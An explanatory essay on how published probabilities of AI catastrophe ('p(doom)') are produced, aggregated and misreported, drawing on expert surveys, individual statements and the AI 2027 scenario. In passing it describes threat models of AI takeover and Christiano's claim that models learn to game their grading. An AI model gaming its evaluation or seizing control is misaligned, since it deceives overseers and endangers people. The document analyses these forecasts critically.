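# Who stands behind published probabilities of AI catastrophe

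## What a published probability of AI catastrophe is and how it is made

A published probability of AI catastrophe is an estimate, usually a percentage, of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It is informally called p(doom). These estimates appear in newspapers, company statements and policy papers, and each begins as the judgement of one or more people. If several people answered, someone also has to combine their answers into a single figure.

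In July 2026, the American news site Axios began its article *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* with a "one-in-five chance" that within five years AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". It credited the figure to experts in an MIT study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 people to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. A reader needs six facts to interpret the one-in-five figure.

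| What to find out | The one-in-five figure |
|---|---|
| The event | Harm from "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" that passes any one of several thresholds: more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as global democratic collapse |
| The deadline | September 2030 |
| The condition | "Business as usual": companies and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI |
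| Who received an invitation | 826 people by routes the researchers could trace, and an unknown number through a public self-nomination form and professional networks |
| Who answered | 163 of the 826; 272 people in all, of whom 120 claimed expertise in this particular risk |
| How many answers became one | The mean, 21.5%, after three rounds of questions |

The definition of the event matters most here. A loss of $100 billion in which nobody died would count as a catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues concede that different experts may have had different harms in mind when they answered. Axios gave the full definition further down, so a reader who stopped at the first sentence would think the experts had put the chance of mass killing at one in five, which nobody in the study had estimated. The condition also matters, since the mean fell to 12% when the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective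 safeguards. Readers also cannot add the risks together. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but the researchers did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated.

### Degrees of belief

Saeri and colleagues write that these figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", but TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* called them "hard numbers". According to the data page of MIT FutureTech, the research group, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The 21.5% is the average number of points given to the catastrophic level.

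Those points express a subjective probability, a person's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1 that obeys the ordinary rules of probability. The mathematician Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to recover such a number from a person's choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the method. Suppose someone is indifferent between having A for certain and a gamble that yields B if X happens and C if it does not. If u stands for how much the person values each outcome, then

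P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

Suppose a gamble gives someone B if X is true and C if X is false. If they value B at 100 and C at 0, and would swap the gamble for a sure thing worth 10, they believe in X to degree 10%. Public figures who offer a p(doom) seldom work it out this carefully. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, puts the number at 10 to 20%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying of everyone who makes such estimates, "They're just giving you their gut feeling."

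A subjective probability can still be useful. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter gives the example of a forecast 70% chance of rain. No instrument can check the 70% the way a thermometer can check a forecast temperature, because it either rains or it doesn't. But people can check the forecaster, by taking all the days given a 70% chance and seeing whether it rained on about 70% of them. A forecaster whose probabilities match the frequencies in this way is well calibrated. *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025), a reply on a statistics blog, objects that most of mathematics rests on assumptions and judgement just as probability does, and that models are useful when people compare their predictions with reality and improve them.

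That comparison is impossible for human extinction, because an event that can happen only once has a frequency of either 0 or 1, and neither matches a forecast of 10%. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If people are still here in 2036, the first will have given that outcome 90% and the second 99%, so the evidence will favour the second by only 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague prophecy was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, drily calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of everyone. Forecasts of smaller AI disasters can be checked, but a good record on those is only indirect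 evidence about extinction.

Past data are of limited help in estimating the probability of AI catastrophe. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses terrorism as an example. Researchers have the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and these follow a clean statistical pattern. Extrapolating the pattern to the death of everyone gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously because the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and those deaths involved systems much weaker than the ones people fear.

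Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, concludes that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign" and meaningless. It is fair to call it a hunch, but calling it meaningless goes too far. The lack of a track record is a reason to distrust the precision of a figure. It does not make 1% and 50% equally reasonable, since people can still examine the arguments behind each.

### Extinction, catastrophe, disempowerment and timelines

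People use "doom" for at least three events. Extinction is the end or near-end of humanity. Catastrophe is the death of some stated share of people, often 10%, although Saeri and colleagues use a far lower threshold. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control, which many people might survive. Extinction is also a catastrophe, so no one can consistently give extinction by a given date a higher probability than catastrophe by that date.

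Reports often conflate different events. Chivers (2026) is headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, but it quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic; Scribner gives the same range as Amodei's estimate of "a catastrophic outcome". A different death threshold can by itself account for much of the gap between two figures. Saeri and colleagues use a threshold of 1 million deaths and compare their results with forecasting tournaments that used 800 million, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

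Deadlines are also easily dropped or changed when a probability is reported. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave no date. Shendruk quoted the sentence correctly but a few lines later restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year, 10% over the decade would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

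A timeline is a separate forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though each source defines it differently. A median date of 2035 means that the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before then as after. A timeline doesn't include an estimate of harm, and a forecaster who expects AGI soon may consider it less dangerous than one who expects it late.

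### Where the figures come from

Published figures come from five kinds of source. An individual statement is one person's number, given in an interview, a post or an essay, and the speaker may not define the event. In a survey, researchers put the same questions to a defined population, such as people who published at certain conferences, and respondents normally don't see one another's answers. A forecasting platform is a website where volunteers enter predictions on questions with written rules for settling them, and can revise those predictions. In a tournament, organisers recruit forecasters for a fixed period and reward them for accuracy or have them argue with each other; 169 people took part in the best-known one on human extinction, in 2022. In an expert panel, organisers use a structured procedure, called expert elicitation, to question people chosen for their knowledge. The 272-expert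 study used a Delphi panel, in which members see the others' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and may change their own.

A figure's pool is the group of people whose answers go into it. Some pools consist of specialists and others of superforecasters, who are generalists whom organisers select for high accuracy on past, mostly short-range questions. Saeri and colleagues preferred specialists because rating 24 technical risks takes knowledge that generalists lack. They accept that this choice may have made their estimates less well calibrated, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

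The response rate is the share of invited people who answered, here 163 out of 826, or 20%. A low rate doesn't distort the average if the people who didn't answer hold similar views to those who did. If their views differ, the resulting error is called non-response bias. Suppose 1,000 people are invited, 200 reply with an average probability of 20%, and the other 800 would have averaged 5%. The average for all 1,000 would be 8%, less than half the published figure. Saeri and colleagues suspect an error in this direction, since people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their peers do.

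The wording of a question can affect the results even more than who replies. A change in answers caused by a question's wording or layout is called a framing effect. titotal reports an extreme case from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament. When asked for a percentage, college graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which had more effect. The respondents were members of the public, and specialists who have thought about the question for years may give more consistent answers. Still, at least one of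 the two medians is wildly wrong as a forecast.

### Turning many answers into one

Aggregation is the rule that makes one figure out of many. Suppose five people give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five:

(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 60) / 5 = 86.1 / 5 = 17.2%.

A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), which gives 0.001001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. The product of these five odds is about 0.0000002, and its fifth root is 0.0457. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.0457 / 1.0457 = 4.4%.

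So the same five opinions support a headline of 4%, 5% or 17%. A change to one answer shows how the rules differ.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer 90% instead of 60% | Lowest answer 0.001% instead of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 17.2% | 23.2% | 17.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 6.1% | 1.8% |

The median is right if the middle person represents the pool and it doesn't matter how far the others are from the middle. The mean is right if each of the five people is equally likely to be the one with the correct probability. With the mean, the most worried person contributes 12 of the 17.2 points. The geometric mean of odds treats the distance from 0.1% to 1% as equal to the distance from 1% to about 9%, which assumes that people who type very small numbers mean them exactly. After the lightning experiment, that assumption looks doubtful, at least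 for the public. A single answer of zero also makes the whole result zero. The one-in-five figure is a mean, and Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the choice of rule may well have affected the figure.

### Measuring opinion and forecasting an event

Some readers use a combined figure to learn what a profession believes, and for them sample size and response rate matter. If half of a profession holds some view, a random sample of 100 will usually find that share to within about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 2,500 to within about 2. Saeri and colleagues give a similar range, 16.9% to 26.4%, around their average of 21.5%. It indicates how much the average might have moved with a different draw of similar experts. The chance of a catastrophe by 2030 could lie far outside that range.

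Other readers want to know what will happen, and for them a larger sample may add very little. Averaging cancels mistakes that point in different directions, but not mistakes that everyone shares, for instance because they read the same essays or took their starting point from the same prominent person. The degree to which forecasters make the same mistakes is called their error correlation. When it is high, the effective number of independent opinions can be a small fraction of the number of people asked. A dozen well-informed people who reasoned separately could therefore forecast better than a thousand who did not, although a dozen is far too few to represent the views of a profession. Shendruk quotes researchers who surveyed thousands of AI authors, about as large a sample as the subject has had, as cautioning that there are signs that "these experts are not accurate forecasters across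 the range of questions we ask."

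## Figures given by one person or a small team

The figure that dominated the news in September 2026 came from one person, Evan Hubinger. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, but gave no probability. Hubinger replied 83 minutes later that Coxon was correct, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced both posts with their times.

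Coxon therefore gave a deadline of about 2030 but no probability, while Hubinger's probability covered the period to September 2036. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes follow-up remarks in which Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low"; he was worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping such a superintelligence aligned, meaning that it would reliably support human aims. These are reasons to be worried, but they don't explain why the number is 10% rather than 3% or 30%.

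### How the figure changed in the retelling

Several journalists mixed up the two posts. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and credited both to Coxon, although Chen's summary further down names Hubinger as the source of the number. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed Hubinger's deadline to Coxon. The subheading of The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" where the text has "within the next decade". Omitting "next" shortens the forecast by up to six years, and the same omission may explain Shendruk's "by 2030".

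Other changes affected the number or the speaker. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, left out "more than" from the 10% figure and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* described Hubinger as a former employee, which made a statement by a serving manager look like a whistleblower's. Brevity doesn't excuse these changes, since a two-paragraph Chinese brief, TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, kept the number, the deadline and the reasoning.

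"More than 10%" is also only a lower limit. Someone who believes 11% and someone who believes 60% could both write it, so a newspaper that prints "one in ten" is reporting only the bottom of the range. The figure still reached politics the next day, when, according to the British radio station Gaydio, the politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

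### Four warnings compared

Hubinger's figure resembles three other well-known warnings. Geoffrey Hinton gave one, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave another in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gave the latest at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026.

| Speaker | Event | Deadline | Probability | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
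| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% | AI is starting to improve itself, and Anthropic has no plan to align superintelligence |
| Hinton, 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | 10% is "not unreasonable" | None; "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and permanent collapse or tyranny | A hundred years | 1 in 10 | Chance of building superhuman AI times chance of losing control of it |
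| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk", no number | Training rewards models for high scores, and they learn to game the grading |

Ord and Hubinger both said about 10%, but if the risk were the same every year, Ord's 10% over a century would be about 0.1% a year and Hubinger's 10% over a decade about 1%. Hubinger's warning is thus roughly ten times as urgent, and it is about a narrower event. Ord is the only one of the four who published the arithmetic. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2020 he put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance of losing control of the future if they do at 20%:

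0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later did the same with six steps. A reader who thinks superhuman AI this century is 90% likely, but accepts Ord's 20%, can replace the first number and get 18%. Nobody can adjust Hubinger's or Hinton's figure in this way. Ord also warned that his estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, a range of about 3% to 30%.

Hinton's remark, which Harford quotes from a BBC interview, is weaker than a forecast, because calling 10% "not unreasonable" allows that other numbers are reasonable too. Reporters have also attached Hinton's usual range to different events. In an interview that Fortune covered, it was a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives 10–20%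 for extinction. If takeover and extinction were equally likely, and extinction came about through takeover, every takeover would kill everyone. Hinton may believe that, but more likely the reports conflate different events. In the interview that Fortune covered, Hinton was firm only that the chance of a takeover is very likely more than 1% and less than 99%.

Christiano's "high risk", as Forbes Australia reported it in *'Sock puppets'* (2026), is even harder to interpret. In September, Chivers had quoted Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term. Neither phrase has a fixed value, so nobody can tell whether the probability rose between the two statements. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, had the same problem in 1951 with an official estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on those words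 what odds they had in mind, and the answers ran from 20% to 80%. Christiano's "high risk" is also a risk of takeover rather than death, though Axios reported that he wrote in September that "most people could die" if humanity lost control.

### Lists of p(doom) values

Articles about AI risk often list famous people's estimates. Scribner lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99% and Elon Musk at around 20%. Scribner also includes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who gives no number but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Shendruk lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at ">0%", Musk at 10–30%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at more than 80%, and the author Eliezer Yudkowsky at more than 95%.

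A journalist chooses the people on such a list for their fame and their striking numbers, so the list is not a small survey. Shendruk's list has five names, and if each range is counted as its midpoint, the median is Musk's 20%. If two prominent sceptics who would say less than 1% replaced Hendrycks and Yudkowsky, the median would fall below 1%, and the list would still be an honest list of prominent people.

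The people on a list may also mean different events by "doom", and neither list gives a deadline for any entry. Old figures stay in circulation. The 10–25% that both lists give for Dario Amodei dates from a 2023 podcast. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". On 9 September 2026 Axios published the older range in one article and the newer figure in another.

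People who are unsure of their number rarely appear on lists. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, called the pace of AI "frankly terrifying" in a reply to Hubinger that Zeteo reprinted, but he didn't know what probability to give extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers spent weeks reading about the subject, but in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026) he declined to argue for any particular position because of uncertainty. He also remarked that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is "not an extreme position" in some circles. The figures a journalist collects therefore depend a good deal on which circle they ask.

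### Signatures

A signature on an open letter gives even less information about the signer's probability estimate. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Both Altman (">0%" on Shendruk's list) and Hendrycks (">80%") signed it.

In 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter asking governments to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed the letter and that the company endorsed it. The quoted request includes no probability, and AI Futures Project notes that people might want pacing for many reasons besides extinction. A person can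 reasonably sign if they think the chance of disaster is high enough to justify the request, so someone whose threshold is 1% could sign with an estimate of 2% or 90%. The number of signatures therefore shows how much support the request has inside the industry, but it can't be used to calculate an average p(doom).

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project

Small teams also publish timelines. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo (formerly of OpenAI), the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. *CAIAC Papers Week 3* (2025), a set of reading notes, summarises it as a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI takes over, and a "slowdown" ending. Semafor later described it as a prediction that "humanity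 doesn't make it", which leaves out the second ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that JD Vance, the US vice president, had read the scenario.

More than 100 people gave the authors feedback, but far fewer set the numbers. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each chose their own parameters for the timeline model behind the scenario, and three forecasters at a company called FutureSearch supplied another set. That makes five people. They could also share an error through the model's structure. In one version, each doubling in the length of task that AI could complete took 10% less time than the doubling before. If the first takes 5 months, then infinitely many doublings take

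5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

The model therefore predicted unlimited ability within about four years, almost regardless of AI's starting ability. titotal pointed this out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Lifland replied publicly, and the team replaced the model at the end of that year.

The dates also moved. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was already 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared, a year later than the title suggests, and by November 2025 it was around 2030. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he leads, has kept revising its forecasts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) cite the latest update in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* as a reason why slowing AI down is urgent. The 2040 in the project's newer essay, *AI 2040*, is a date to which its six authors want to delay superintelligence, not a forecast.

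In December 2026 the project published a different kind of estimate, shortly after Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calculated that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland used the project's model of AI progress, which lets forecasters compare arrival dates with and without a pause. The effect is small because only the pretraining run stops and the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

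This kind of estimate can be more reliable than the dates behind it, because an error that shifts both dates equally cancels out. It still depends on the model being right about how much pretraining contributes to progress. Lifland also estimated the effect of making companies wait before using a new model for research. The example run he links for this opens with settings labelled "eli-adjusted", so at least that run seems to start from one person's judgement.

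Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached results similar to Lifland's for the same waiting periods. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, while Lifland estimated that it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, the agreement is a check on the calculation but adds little evidence that the model is right.

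### How far to trust one forecaster

The best reason to listen to individuals is that some have thought about the question for far longer than any survey respondent will. Gowers describes the debate as layers of arguments, replies and replies to the replies, and admits that his own objections used to come from the bottom layer. People inside AI companies also have information that outsiders lack. Hubinger is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence and how fast its models are improving. Inside knowledge helps less in judging whether a loss of control would lead to everyone's death, because no laboratory has observed that step.

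Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a percentage from the head of alignment science sounds like an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction. The objection is fair. Axios reports that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but the public has no way to know that. The security experts in Hall (2026), *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, prefer to argue from recorded incidents, and they call for tighter oversight rather than panic. Their evidence is easier to check but less directly relevant to systems that don't exist yet.

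People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so a high number from someone in such a job is partly a result of who applied. This bias is a more plausible influence on Hubinger's post than the marketing motive some critics suspect. Hubinger wrote weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC, as PinkNews reported, that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". But a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to announce that it has no plan for controlling its future product.

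Reporters then select again. If 20 researchers post their estimates and they quote only the highest, readers of the coverage will see the most extreme number and not the other 19, even if every researcher was sincere and careful.

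## Surveys of AI researchers

In a survey, the organisers choose whom to ask before anyone gives a number, so the results don't depend on which famous names a journalist selects. The best-known survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run it four times under Katja Grace, asking nearly the same questions each time. The group emails people who recently published at leading AI conferences.

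| Round | Invited | Responses | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Year with even odds of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 259 on the date question | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | About 4,271 authors from the same two | 738 (17%) | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 18,459 authors from six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | Similar method | Results not released by October 2025 | – | – |

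The results of the 2024 survey are long overdue. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked a forum for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace answered that the results should be out soon. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed them as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field from April 2026, cites the 2023 round. The figures in circulation therefore show what researchers thought in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release.

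### From 20,066 addresses to an answer about extinction

For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Of those addresses, 1,607 failed. The 2,778 people who answered at least one question were 15% of the 18,459 with working addresses.

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction, and almost all of them answered it. All three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline.

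| Version | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by "future AI advances" | 149 answers, median 5%, mean 15.7% | 1,321 answers, median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 162 answers, median 10%, mean 20.5% | 661 answers, median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Caused by "future AI advances" within the next 100 years | Not asked | 655 answers, median 5%, mean 14.4% |

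The three 2023 groups total 2,637 people, or 95% of respondents. In each version, a minority of very high answers pulls the mean far above the median. The middle half of the answers to the first version spanned 19 percentage points, so the median of 5% doesn't show that researchers agreed on that figure.

The survey question covered both human extinction and permanent disempowerment, but news coverage left out the second. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of January 2024 were variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the 5% respondents meant for literal extinction, and suspects from written comments that the share is low.

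The second row contains a logical problem. A disaster caused by loss of control is one of the disasters that AI advances could cause, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet it got the higher median in both years. After the first occurrence, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) offered two explanations: chance differences between two small groups, or the representativeness heuristic, a habit of finding a specific story more probable than a general one that includes it. The larger groups of 2023 make chance a poor explanation. The means differed by 3.2 points, and the standard error of that difference is

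√(26² / 661 + 23² / 1,321) = 1.2 points,

where 26 and 23 are the standard deviations of the answers. A gap of 2.7 standard errors would rarely come about by luck. Naming a cause seems to have raised people's answers.

In a separate question, all respondents were asked to assume that human-level AI will exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, which Grace and colleagues treat as agreement between the questions. The means were further apart, at 9% for the worst outcome and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. The worst outcome had the lower mean even though it sounds like the broader category and the question took the existence of the AI for granted. A likely reason is the layout, since people dividing 100 points among five boxes have fewer left for the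 last box than people filling in a single blank.

### The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction

The widely repeated claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI comes from the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey. It is based on the version of the question about human inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, so at least 81 of the 162 people who answered that version gave 10% or more. Those 162 people were 22% of the 738 respondents and 4% of the researchers AI Impacts had contacted.

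Some critics took the small number of answers, 162, as a sign that most respondents had skipped the question. Grace correctly replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that those respondents never saw it. The survey is too long for anyone to answer in full, so AI Impacts shows most questions to a random subset of respondents, which is an unbiased sample of the whole group. With 162 people, the sampling error on a share of one half is about 8 percentage points either way, which is tolerable for a claim about "half". The 2023 round repeated the question with 661 people, and 51% of them gave a probability of 10% or more.

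Because of random assignment, the 162 are representative of the 738, but the 738 may not be representative of the 4,271, because respondents chose whether to take part. The claim also relies on the wording that drew the highest answers and omits the phrase about disempowerment. Another 2022 result was close to one half: 48% of respondents gave at least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome, but this fell to 38% in 2023. A quarter of respondents to the same 2022 question put the chance at zero, which people who quote the survey seldom mention.

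In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of those who answered, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something about as bad.

### Who did not answer

In the 2023 survey, 85% of the people with working addresses didn't respond. Among those who did, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9%, if no non-respondent would have done so, to 94%, if all of them would have. Only evidence about the non-respondents can narrow that range.

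Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined his invitation to take part because he thought many of the questions took the point of view of people who fear extinction. His refusal is an example of non-response bias.

AI Impacts tried to keep researchers' views on AI risk from affecting who answered its survey. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The group also announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and paid $50 for a task with a median length of 16 minutes, after a trial in which payment raised the response rate substantially. But the emails linked to earlier rounds and gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so recipients who were curious or already knew the survey could guess that it would ask about risk. In 2022 Grace tried different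 combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Each combination had a response rate of about 8 to 9% before the later reminders, though Grace says this was not a careful experiment.

Only about 5% of respondents quit partway through, and an ordinary question got an answer from 96% of the people who saw it, on average. AI Impacts calculated a worst case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people, and another 5%, also among the least worried, skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median. Sceptics who quit partway through therefore can't have changed the result. The calculation doesn't cover people like Dietterich, who never started.

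To learn about them, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't.

| Group | Likelihood of responding, compared with everyone invited | Opinions of those who did respond |
|---|---|---|
| Working in industry | 61% | Median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, as in academia |
| Women | 66% | Fewer extreme expectations, good or bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59.0% gave at least 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome, against 57.8% of everybody |
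| Studied in Asia | 84% | Median of 10%, against 5% for North America and Europe |

None of these gaps could change the overall figure much, and the last one suggests that the published median is slightly too low. Experience makes more difference than citations. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, only 48% of people with 20 or more years in their field gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%. But such comparisons can detect bias only if it varies with sex, region, employer or seniority. Two professors of the same age with the same number of citations can disagree completely about AI risk, and one of them may have deleted the survey invitation because of their view.

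The only direct evidence on why people refuse the survey comes from twelve people out of tens of thousands, who used a link AI Impacts gave non-respondents in 2024 to explain themselves. Two of the twelve refused partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Both objections suggest people who worry less than average about extinction, so refusals like theirs would raise the published figure. Grace roughly estimates that opinion might explain 10% of refusals, but considers even that unlikely.

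It is possible to calculate how much such refusals would matter. Suppose that some fraction f of the non-respondents stayed away because they thought the risk was negligible, and that all the others think like the respondents. The share of everyone invited who would give at least 5% is then

0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × (1 − f) × 57.8%.

With f at 10%, the share is 53% and the median stays at 5%. The median would drop below 5% if f exceeded about 16%, and twelve replies are too few to rule that out. In the 2022 data, 25% of respondents answered zero, so about 55% of non-respondents would have had to answer zero to bring the median to zero. Non-response could therefore easily have raised the median from 2% or 3% to 5%, but it is unlikely to account for all of the concern.

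These surveys can also be biased in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that they may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and who could expect AI to arrive sooner than it will or worry too little about it.

A survey's result can depend heavily on who chooses to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a close variant of the first extinction question. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey. The wording and answer format differed a little, and AI had advanced for more than two years in between, but much of the tenfold gap must come from who chose to attend. If the AI Impacts survey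 had attracted respondents in the same way, its median would hardly have been so low.

### Whether 5% is an estimate or a default

Grace's best argument against the charge that worried people inflated the figure comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal". Others chose "very little", for which the survey's example was "I can't remember thinking about this", or "a little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so excluding everyone with a strong interest in the subject does not change the headline figure.

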